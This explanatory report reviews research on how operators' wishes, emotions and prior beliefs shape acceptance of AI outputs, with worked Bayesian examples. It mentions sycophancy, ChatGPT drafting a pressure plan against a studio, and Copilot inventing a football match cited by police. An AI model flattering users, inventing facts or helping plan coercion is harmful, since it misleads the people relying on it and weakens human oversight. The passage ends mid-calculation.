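# How emotion and motivated reasoning affect whether people accept AI outputs

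## What does it mean to accept an AI output, and how is acceptance measured?

People act on AI outputs in medicine, policing, law, business and war. In many of these settings, a person called the operator has the job of checking the output first. The output may be a prediction, a recommendation or a draft, and the operator accepts, changes or rejects it. Operators have moods, and they often want a particular answer. Psychologists have studied for decades how feelings and wishes bias judgement. The research on how they affect the use of AI is newer and has many more gaps.

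A lawsuit in Delaware produced an unusually detailed record of one such operator. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds, maker of the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million, and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue passed a threshold. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected that the sequel would trigger a payment of about $192 million. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, found that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". A colleague warned Kim that Krafton would probably still owe the payment if it fired the studio's leaders. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which replied that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". He complained about the contract and soon went back to ask what to do if the studio's leaders refused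 a deal. This time ChatGPT produced a plan to put pressure on the studio, which included locking it out of its own publishing platform. Over the next month Krafton carried out most of the plan, and on 1 July it fired the three leaders. The court held that Krafton had broken its contract. Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, reported that the two sides later settled.

The evidence is too weak to show that Kim rejected the output he disliked and accepted the one he liked. He complained to his colleague that this was a contract "under which we can only be dragged around", which suggests that he believed the unwelcome answer. The two outputs also answered different questions, and nobody knows what an executive with no stake in the payment would have done with the same plan. Kim had deleted the chat that contained the unwelcome answer, so its full wording is lost.

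The case raises the question of whether people's wishes and feelings change which AI outputs they accept. This matters because human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, reject or stop what it does, depends on people catching the system's mistakes. An operator who checks carefully only when an output is unwelcome will miss mistakes in welcome ones. To find out whether operators behave this way, researchers need to measure acceptance and compare welcome outputs with unwelcome ones of the same quality.

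### Trust and reliance

Most researchers define trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The definition comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) repeats it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output.

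Trusting an AI system and accepting its output often go together, but either can occur alone. A caseworker with forty files left may approve a recommendation that she distrusts, and a forecaster may praise a model in a questionnaire and then submit his own number. Studies that measure only stated trust therefore provide little evidence about which outputs people would accept, so evidence about behaviour deserves more weight here.

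### The weight of advice

For numerical judgements, the usual measure of reliance comes from a simple procedure. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice, and makes a second estimate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, give the formula for what they call weight on advice, which other researchers call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

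Suppose a participant first estimates 100, sees advice of 200, and ends at 130. She has moved 30 of the 100 points between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully. Some people move away from the advice or overshoot it, which gives values below 0 or above 1. Logg and colleagues reset these to 0 and 1 respectively. When the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

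Logg and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments moved, on average, about 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice they received. If the adviser is one randomly chosen person, someone who wants to be accurate should generally move about 50 percent, since neither is more likely to be right. Most people therefore underweight advice from anyone, so a weight of 0.3 on an algorithm's advice may reflect ordinary attachment to one's own first guess rather than distrust of algorithms.

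The formula makes it easy to say what a biased pattern would look like. Take a manager who hopes to launch a product and wants the sales forecast to be high. If she gives a weight of 0.6 to advice that raises her forecast and 0.2 to equally accurate advice that lowers it, she shows selective adherence: she follows advice more readily when it matches what she already believes or wants. Say her first estimate is always 100, and the advice is 150 half the time and 50 the other half. Her final estimates are then 130 and 90, which average 110. A colleague who gives every piece of advice a weight of 0.4 ends at 120 and 80, which average 100. Both managers have a mean weight of 0.4, but only one of them has drifted towards the number she was hoping for. (Whether a wish or a reasonable prior belief produced the gap is a harder matter, which the weights alone cannot settle.)

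Many decisions are not numerical, such as whether an officer approves a target or whether a judge detains or releases a defendant. For these, researchers count how often the final decision agrees with the AI output. A better measure is how often people switch after they learn that the output contradicts their first choice. Simple agreement overstates reliance because it includes people who would have made the same decision without the AI. Field cases rarely include a recorded first choice. The Krafton case is typical in lacking one, though Kim was already exploring dismissals before he opened the chatbot.

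### Right outputs, wrong outputs and the names for each mistake

Reliance is appropriate when the operator accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, so more reliance is not better or worse in itself. There are four possible cases, because an output can be correct or wrong and the operator can accept or reject it.

| | The operator accepts | The operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a good output goes to waste |
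| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error gets through | Appropriate reliance: the operator catches the error |

Research on automation bias began in aircraft cockpits. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In 1998, Mosier's group defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues instead of searching carefully for information. These include errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong cue, and errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because no alert came.

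Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance because the term applies only when contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a bad instruction with no sign that anything is wrong does not show automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees it and follows the machine anyway. An output the operator hoped for could plausibly encourage either form, since it gives them a reason to stop looking for contrary evidence and a reason to explain away any they find.

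The two standard explanations of automation bias are that people want to save mental effort and that they trust machines too much. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025 with 19,774 participants, add other influences such as professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of verifying an output. None of these factors concerns the result an operator hopes for.

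Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. After watching an algorithm make mistakes, many of their participants chose a person's forecasts over the algorithm's, although the algorithm was more accurate on average. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human, so the paper does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although later writers often cite it as proof that they do.

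They call the reverse tendency algorithm appreciation. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had produced the figure, and others read, correctly, that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The figure was one pound off. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The effect weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among national security professionals who make forecasts for a living. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

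The two findings are compatible, because participants saw the algorithm's errors in the 2015 experiments but not in the 2019 weight-guessing task. Both predate ChatGPT, and the 2019 "algorithm" was a simple average, so we can learn little from the exact numbers about how people treat a current language model. A more basic limitation for this report is that someone guessing a stranger's weight for a small prize has no reason to prefer 163 pounds to 180, so experiments of this kind measure how much people rely on a source when they want only to be right.

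An average taken from such a task can be accurate and still show no sign of selective adherence. Imagine 200 outputs, half of them welcome to the operator, with 80 percent of each half right. One operator accepts 70 percent of each half. Another accepts 90 percent of the welcome outputs and 50 percent of the unwelcome ones. Neither operator's choices depend on whether an output is right. Both accept 140 outputs, including 28 wrong ones, and reject 48 right ones, so their tables of four cases are identical. But 14 of the first operator's 28 wrong acceptances are welcome outputs, compared with 18 of the second's.

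The two operators' totals differ when the AI's errors are no longer spread evenly between welcome and unwelcome outputs. If all 40 wrong outputs are welcome, the first operator passes 28 of them and the second passes 36. This could realistically happen with systems prone to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. An auditor who had measured the second operator on a neutral task would not have known to expect so many missed errors.

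### Wishes, beliefs and feelings

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. The standard account of how wishes affect judgement comes from a 1990 research review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to be correct whatever the answer, from directional goals, where a person wants to arrive at a particular answer. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) argues that both goals can be strong at the same time. A doctor, for example, can badly want the right diagnosis and also badly want it not to be cancer. The paper reserves the term motivated reasoning for cases where the directional goal dominates.

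Kunda also argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable, one that might persuade a neutral observer. AI may make such justifications easier to build, since it can produce a fluent argument for almost any position in seconds, but this is an inference from the theory and needs testing. Krafton's case does not fit this account neatly. ChatGPT's plan did supply reasons, such as protecting quality and the fans' trust, but the court found that the company's later justifications for the firings were pretexts. A person who knowingly uses a pretext is deceiving others, whereas motivated reasoning requires the reasoner to be at least half convinced.

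Researchers disagree about which preferences are strong enough to bias reasoning. Kunda counted any preference about the outcome as a directional goal, including a wish for money or to avoid effort. Hutmacher and colleagues describe others who suspect that such preferences bias reasoning only when they involve a person's identity or self-image. The difference matters to operators because a reviewer who wants to clear a queue before lunch has a directional goal by Kunda's definition, but perhaps not by the narrower one.

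Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring information that fits an existing belief, whether or not the person wants that belief to be true. A parent who is convinced that a child is ill, and hates the thought, can read every symptom as proof. In practice, confirmation bias is hard to separate from motivated reasoning. In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv be kept away from a match in Birmingham. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, concluded in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that confirmation bias about the fans had shaped the recommendation. A police report of 24 October cited an earlier match against West Ham that never took place, and an interviewee told Cooke that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

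That report came eight days after the local safety group had decided on the ban, so the invented match cannot have caused the decision. However, the inquiry by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), found that a police letter of 10 October already contained some questionable material from an AI search. By 24 October, the force not only held a belief about the fans but was also defending a criticised recommendation, and the invented match suited both. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), was still investigating five people in August and had reached no findings.

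Emotion is a separate influence, and psychologists classify it by source. An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated to the decision, such as a radiologist's anger after a quarrel at home. An integral emotion comes from the decision, its stakes or the AI system, such as the radiologist's fear of missing a tumour or irritation with software that keeps raising false alarms. Because incidental emotion is unrelated to whether the output is right, any change it causes in reliance is unjustified by the evidence. The influence of integral emotion is harder to judge, because fear of a serious mistake can be a good reason to check again, and irritation at false alarms may reflect a fair estimate of the software's quality.

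A feeling may also affect acceptance without favouring any particular answer. An angry operator might discount every output, welcome or not, which would lower the average weight of advice and make the effect easy to see.

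## How can the effect of a wish be told apart from a reasonable prior belief?

Unlike anger, a wish produces selective adherence, but so can a reasonable prior belief. Operators often both want and believe the same answer, so an observer who sees an operator accept one output and find fault with the next cannot tell whether the wish or the belief is responsible.

### Why a welcome output might get less checking

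In the proposed mechanism, an operator notices whether an output suits her. If it does, she accepts it after a glance. Otherwise she looks for faults by rereading the input data, asking whether the system has handled similar cases before, or running the query again in different words. Most outputs have some weakness, so she usually finds one and can reject the output for a reason she could defend to a colleague. Every fault she finds may be real, but her judgments are still biased because she didn't look for faults in the outputs she liked.

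The classic evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, in Decision Science News, reprints a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert. Ditto and Lopez told participants that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. The researchers told some participants that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who hoped for green watched it much longer before they accepted the result.

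In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by uncovering cards with information about him, one at a time, and they could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. The cards strongly suggested that he was unintelligent. Participants who liked him kept uncovering cards, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

Both experiments measure how much people check, but psychologists disagree about whether that is the main thing a wish changes. Hutmacher and colleagues contrast this "quantity of processing" view with a "quality of processing" view, in which people apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome information. For example, someone may compare a politician she likes with other politicians, but compare one she dislikes with how politicians ought to behave. Similarly, an operator might ask whether a welcome output is better than a colleague's guess,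 but ask whether an unwelcome one is free of error. If she spent five minutes on each, measuring her time would not reveal the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues note that both processes could operate together, and that researchers still lack good ways to measure them separately.

### The same behaviour without a wish

Someone with no wish should also doubt a source that contradicts a well-supported belief. A thermometer that shows 45°C in a snowstorm is probably broken. The objection applies to the saliva test too. Most healthy people have reason to think they do not have a dangerous deficiency, so a strip that indicated one would surprise them, and they might wait longer simply because they expected the strip to change.

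Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that, for this kind of reason, the usual study designs often undermine conclusions about motive. Edwards and Smith (1996) already described it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinise arguments.

A worked example shows how large the effect of a prior belief can be. A document examiner at a bank is 80 percent sure that a signature is genuine, and she does not care whether it is. The bank has given her a new AI tool, which she thinks is equally likely to be 90 percent accurate or no better than a coin toss.

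If the tool is accurate, it will agree with her in two situations: the signature is genuine and the tool is right, or the signature is forged and the tool is wrong. The probability of agreement is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the probability of disagreement is 0.26. A useless tool agrees half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

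probability that the tool is accurate, if it agrees = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.37 / 0.62 ≈ 60%

probability that the tool is accurate, if it disagrees = (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.13 / 0.38 ≈ 34%

She started at 50 percent, so a single output has created a gap of about 25 points in how much she trusts the tool. The gap comes entirely from her confidence that the signature is genuine, and would be just as large if she were hoping for a forgery.

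She should also check more carefully after a disagreement, so unequal checking doesn't prove that a wish influenced her. Her confidence that the signature is genuine rises from 80 to about 90 percent when the tool agrees and falls to about 63 percent when it disagrees. If she goes with the likelier answer, she will be wrong in about 10 percent of cases where the tool agrees and 37 percent of cases where it disagrees. A thorough check will therefore prevent almost four times as many mistakes per case after a disagreement.

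Her prior belief allows her to think less of the tool when it disagrees with her, but she must also become less sure of the signature. An operator who goes from 80 percent sure to 90 after every agreement, but stays at 80 after every disagreement, is breaking the rules of probability. Researchers can rarely detect this outside an artificial task, because they do not know how reliable the operator initially thought the tool was. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, argue more generally that comparing a person's beliefs before and after receiving information cannot show whether the change was rational unless one also knows how the person should have interpreted the information.

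### Designs that can separate the two

Researchers can separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief by randomly assigning what a person stands to gain, holding prior belief constant, measuring how much checking people do, or paying people for accuracy.

Random assignment can separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief because the experimenter creates the wish, so it doesn't come with different beliefs. In an experiment in Qiao's *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a computer picked one of two urns with known probabilities, drew a coloured ball from it and showed the ball to the participant, who estimated the probability that it came from Urn X. In one part, participants earned more money if the urn was X. The prize raised their estimates for Urn X by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

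The prize had a larger than average effect on a minority of participants. The ball could have come from either of two sets of urns, and its colour could mean different things depending on the set. More than 60 percent of participants roughly averaged over the two possibilities, as Bayes' rule requires, and the prize moved them by 0.5 points. About 17 percent picked whichever set best explained the ball and ignored the other, and the prize moved them by 8.4 points. When an AI output contradicts an operator, either the AI or the operator could be mistaken, so there are also two explanations to weigh. Wishes may have the most effect on operators who settle on one explanation instead of weighing both, though the urn results alone don't establish this.

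Little and Nunnari varied the order of information. A perfectly rational person should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. But if a fact gives people a side to favour, learning it first could bias how they interpret the rest. In their first study, participants read arguments about real US ballot propositions and learned, either before or after the arguments, which party tended to support each one. The endorsements had a large influence, but it was no larger when they came first, so the study found no sign of motivated reasoning.

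In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. An operator who has to defend a decision already made, as West Midlands Police did over the football ban, is more like the participants who knew their side from the start.

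The document examiner's arithmetic suggests another approach. If she had been 50 percent sure of the signature, an accurate tool and a useless one would each have agreed with her half the time, so she could not have judged the tool's quality from its answer. Thaler (2020) built an experiment on this principle in *The Fake News Effect*. Participants answered factual questions, such as how crime had changed under Barack Obama, by giving a number that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants estimated the probability that their message came from the truthful source.

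Thaler writes a person's judgement of the source as a sum. In words:

log odds that the source is truthful, after the message = log odds before the message + weight of the message as evidence + pull of the wish

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the last term is zero. The middle term was also zero because participants had just said that both directions were equally likely, so any difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages should come from the wish. On political topics, the participants, about 1,000 Americans, rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that did not. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics, and a preregistered replication a year later found the same pattern.

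This is the cleanest evidence here that a wish can change how much people trust a source. The effect is much smaller than the document examiner's reasonable 25 points, so a study that left prior beliefs in place could easily fail to isolate it. Thaler lists three earlier experiments in which people responded more to good news than to bad, and five that found no support for this difference.

Measures of checking are useful when researchers combine them with one of these methods. An experiment could give all operators the same evidence and the same stated odds, and pay a randomly chosen half of them a bonus if a loan application turns out to be sound. It would then record who opens the applicant's file before accepting the AI's verdict. Different prior beliefs could not explain extra checking of unwelcome verdicts in this design. The record would still miss an operator who opened every file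 but read some of them more leniently.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to set a wish aside. A large enough bonus should get someone to follow advice she knows is good but dislikes taking, but it gives her no reason to follow advice she honestly thinks is bad. Payment can also change how people use advice in general. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake, and more of their answers were correct. An effect of payment therefore suggests a wish only if it narrows the gap between how much people rely on welcome and unwelcome advice, rather than just lowering reliance overall.

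### A test with partisan advisers

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, used payment to find out why people discount advice from political opponents. They asked 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans in the United States to rate the accuracy of ten non-political news headlines from 1 to 7, including one about a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. After rating a headline, each participant saw another person's rating and then rated the headline again. The other person was described as either a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump or a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden.

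The advice was the same in every condition and always matched the average verdict of three professional fact-checkers, so participants would have earned most by copying it. The second rating paid at most one cent for half of them and up to $10 for the other half, falling to $8 if they were one point off and $2 if they were two points off.

Zhang and Rand used a variant of the weight of advice to measure how far people moved towards the advice. It adds one to the denominator so that a one-point move to match the advice does not count as total acceptance. In the regression, Democrats moved about 0.08 less when the adviser was a Republican, on a scale where 0 means no movement. This gap was highly significant, while Republicans showed no significant gap (p = 0.46).

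Zhang and Rand had expected the higher bonus to shrink the bias, as it should if people were giving up money to avoid agreeing with opponents, but it did not. Among Democrats, raising the maximum bonus a thousandfold had no significant effect on the gap (p = 0.51).

The researchers then asked which party's supporters had done better at the task. Both groups favoured their own side, Democrats much more strongly, and offering $10 for a correct answer didn't change these beliefs. The two groups' first ratings were almost equally accurate. When participants learned that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, their beliefs shifted about 19 percentage points in its favour, compared with about 12 points when the same feedback favoured their own party. People determined to think badly of their opponents should have resisted evidence that those opponents had done better. Zhang and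 Rand concluded that Democrats discounted Republican advice because they sincerely, but wrongly, thought it was worse.

This null result is good evidence that participants did not knowingly give up accuracy out of dislike, but it is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning. Someone whose wishes have already shaped her beliefs thinks she is being accurate, so paying her to be accurate may change nothing. Zhang and Rand accept that motives may have helped to form the beliefs, that $10 may have been too little, and that a null result does not prove there is no effect.

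The study also differs from an AI operator's situation because the advisers were people and the headlines were chosen so that neither party would care whether they were true. Participants could have had a motive to reject the source, but they had little reason to want a particular answer. The results therefore apply more directly to an operator who distrusts a particular company's AI than to one who hopes for a high sales forecast.

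### When is a prior belief reasonable?

The Democrats' belief was sincere but mistaken, which shows that scepticism can be unreasonable even when no wish is behind it. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a dispute about when scepticism is reasonable. On one view, people's convictions usually rest on experience and argument, so it is rational to expect more flaws in evidence that contradicts them. On the other, people should judge evidence the same way whether or not they agree with its conclusion, because their agreement has nothing to do with its quality. The first view depends on how people acquired their convictions. If they chose their sources because they liked what those sources said, a wish has already influenced the prior belief.

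Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024) tried to measure the effects of preferences and prior beliefs together in four studies with 4,010 participants. As Hutmacher and colleagues describe it, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, and only some of them knew its results. Both beliefs and preferences contributed to biased judgements. But people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works, so asking about each separately cannot fully separate their effects.

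*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) models mathematically how a wish might override evidence. In this model, a person first estimates how probable each hypothesis is, then unconsciously adopts the one with the highest expected value. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of being true, and accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false. Its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If the rival hypothesis has an expected value of only 2, the person adopts the unlikely one. An observer who sees only the final belief can't tell whether this process or a strong prior produced it.

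Hutmacher and colleagues regard motivated reasoning as a real and robust phenomenon, even though many studies cannot show that a wish caused the bias they measured. They also note that many experiments have no correct answer to judge people against, since nobody can say exactly how convincing an argument about gun control should be. Research on AI outputs often does have a correct answer, because a signature is either genuine or forged and a forecast can be compared with later sales. Researchers can therefore count the errors an operator lets through in each direction, even when they cannot tell whether a wish or a belief made her less careful.

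## Do people follow AI advice more when it matches what they already believe?

Researchers can study the effect of beliefs more easily than the effect of wishes, because they can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, or use a stereotype that many people already hold. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) used a stereotype in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, which turned selective adherence to algorithms into a formal hypothesis for research on public administration. They predicted that decision-makers would follow advice more often when it fits a stereotype of the person they are judging. They also expected this bias to be stronger when the advice comes from an algorithm, since a number from a seemingly neutral machine might make a prejudiced decision feel legitimate.

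### Three experiments on dismissing a teacher

The participants played board members of a Dutch high school who had to dismiss one of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. About half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. One teacher scored 4, one 6 and one 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation. Participants therefore had to choose between following the scores and following the written evaluations, and the researchers counted them as following the scores if they dismissed the teacher with the 4.

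In February 2020, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked 605 Dutch citizens which teacher to dismiss, and few followed the score they were given. Among them, 11.5 percent followed the algorithm's score and 11.9 percent followed the consultants' score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected people to defer more to the algorithm than to human experts, but found no sign of it. Roughly four in five people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

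A month later the researchers repeated the task with 904 citizens and varied the surname of the teacher with the 4. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name, and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan background, who often face negative stereotypes. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, who were the only ones analyzed, 12.3 percent followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan-Dutch name and 8.6 percent when she had the Dutch one. The researchers had preregistered a directional prediction, so they used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.04. The two-sided value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5 against 7 percent and was no longer significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample.

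Other researchers usually cite this as evidence about algorithms. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, for example, describe the participants as significantly more likely to rely on automation when an algorithm gave negative feedback about someone from a stereotyped minority. The results for each source of advice don't support that description:

| Participants | Source of the score | Followed it for a Moroccan-Dutch teacher | Followed it for a Dutch teacher |
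|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, 2020 | Algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Citizens, 2020 | Human experts | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Algorithm | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Human experts | 7.1% | 10.7% |

Among citizens who thought the score came from an algorithm, the gap was one percentage point (about 22 of 189 people against 23 of 216). Nearly all of the overall effect came from those who thought human experts had produced the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reply, in effect, that the difference between the two sources was not significant either (p = 0.147), so the overall effect should count for both. That is a normal way to read such data, but they concede that their test for that difference had limited statistical power. The experiment gives weak evidence that a stereotype affected decisions overall, and almost none that it affected how people used an algorithm.

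Another weakness of the design is that El Amrani always had the lowest score. A participant who found the score more convincing because of her name would dismiss her, but so would a prejudiced participant who ignored the scores. A version in which El Amrani scored 8 would have helped to tell the two apart.

In February 2021 the researchers gave the task to 1,345 Dutch civil servants, and the pattern reversed. The 1,203 of Dutch descent followed the low score for 5.0 percent of Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3 percent of Dutch teachers, a significant difference (two-sided p = 0.02). The civil servants also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the human experts, by 4.8 to 8.6 percent. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud.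 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Another possible explanation they mention is that participants may have wanted to look unprejudiced because the survey panel was linked to the government.

Across the two experiments combined, about 6 percent of participants who saw an algorithm's score followed it when the teacher was Moroccan-Dutch, and 8 percent when the teacher was Dutch. This comparison is crude because the samples differed and the scandal happened between the experiments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also point out that survey experiments often fail to detect discrimination that exists in real decisions, so a small effect in a survey could be larger in practice. That is a fair reason to keep studying the question, but it doesn't make this gap stronger evidence.

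Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people to choose candidates for two jobs with the help of a hiring algorithm whose scores they could edit. Half of them received racially biased scores, which differed between similarly qualified applicants. This group changed more scores than the group with unbiased scores did, which suggests that people don't generally welcome advice just because it fits a stereotype.

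However, when asked directly, about 60 percent of the people who saw biased scores did not report noticing the bias. Those with a more negative attitude towards the applicants were less likely to report it. This is a correlation, and some people may have noticed the bias without wanting to say so. But if the pattern holds up, the reviewers who share an algorithm's bias are the least likely to catch it, even though reviewers as a group correct some of its errors.

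### Risk scores and race

American courts use statistical risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a similar score and tested it on 554 people from the online platform Mechanical Turk. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated the chance that each would be rearrested or fail to appear in court if released. One group also saw the risk score, which did not use race. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates.

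Most people in the group with scores never made an estimate without one, so Green and Chen could not calculate an ordinary weight of advice. They compared the two groups' average estimates for the same defendant:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

The score's average influence was 0.61, on the same scale as the weight of advice. When the score was higher than the estimate people made on their own, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02). When the score was lower, its influence was nearly the same for both groups (0.61 and 0.60). A higher score raised the average risk estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.076).

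Green and Chen also found that participants went above the score for 30 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these departures once the analysis controlled for factors such as previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the black defendants. Participants apparently raised their estimates when they saw a long criminal record, even though the score already used most of this information, so they counted the record twice. Someone with no view about race could make this mistake in using the advice.

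In a larger follow-up with 1,156 participants, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen found a much wider gap. When people saw the score together with the defendant's description, scores that pointed to a higher risk had an influence of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The influence was also greater for black defendants in the earlier experiment, but the figure for white defendants fell from 0.54 to 0.12 in nearly the same task, so I would trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

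Some participants in the follow-up had to write down their own estimate before they saw the score and could then revise it. For them the gap was 0.07, or 81.5 percent smaller. The comparison is not exact, because Green and Chen measured influence on these participants from each person's own first estimate, but measured influence on the others from another group's average. However, the racial gap in departures from the score, which they measured the same way for everyone, also fell, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

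All of these participants were lay people, and none of their estimates affected a real defendant. Judges see many more cases and answer for the results, so their behaviour could differ in either direction.

### When the operator answers first

Clinicians often have a diagnosis in mind before an AI gives one. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave written cases to mental health professionals and to psychology students who knew how to assess and triage patients. After making a first diagnosis, they saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendation more when it agreed with their diagnosis, and those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when it disagreed.

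Acceptance overstates how much the psychologists relied on the AI, because those whose diagnosis already matched the AI's had nothing to change. The finding about expertise is also hard to interpret. The people who claimed to be experts may really have been better at diagnosis, which would justify giving more weight to their own judgement, or they may have been overconfident. Neither explanation involves wanting a particular diagnosis.

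*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that recorded what people did after an AI contradicted them. Each of 81 lay people read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, which the researchers had written, and answered again. The recommendation agreed with them in four cases and disagreed in the other four. Whether the voice sounded human or machine-like made no measurable difference.

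Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of cases when the AI disagreed and in 1.2 percent when it agreed. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide when the AI disagreed and 2.7 seconds when it agreed.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that simple deference to the AI could explain the changed diagnoses. They base their argument for confirmation bias on confidence and speed. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence when the AI disagrees with them as they would gain when it agrees.

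This argument fails, because people can switch to another diagnosis. Imagine someone who thinks that diagnosis A is 60 percent likely, and that B and C are 20 percent likely each. She believes that the AI is right 80 percent of the time and that its mistakes are split evenly between the wrong answers. Bayes' rule gives:

probability of A, if the AI says A = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 92%

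probability of B, if the AI says B = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

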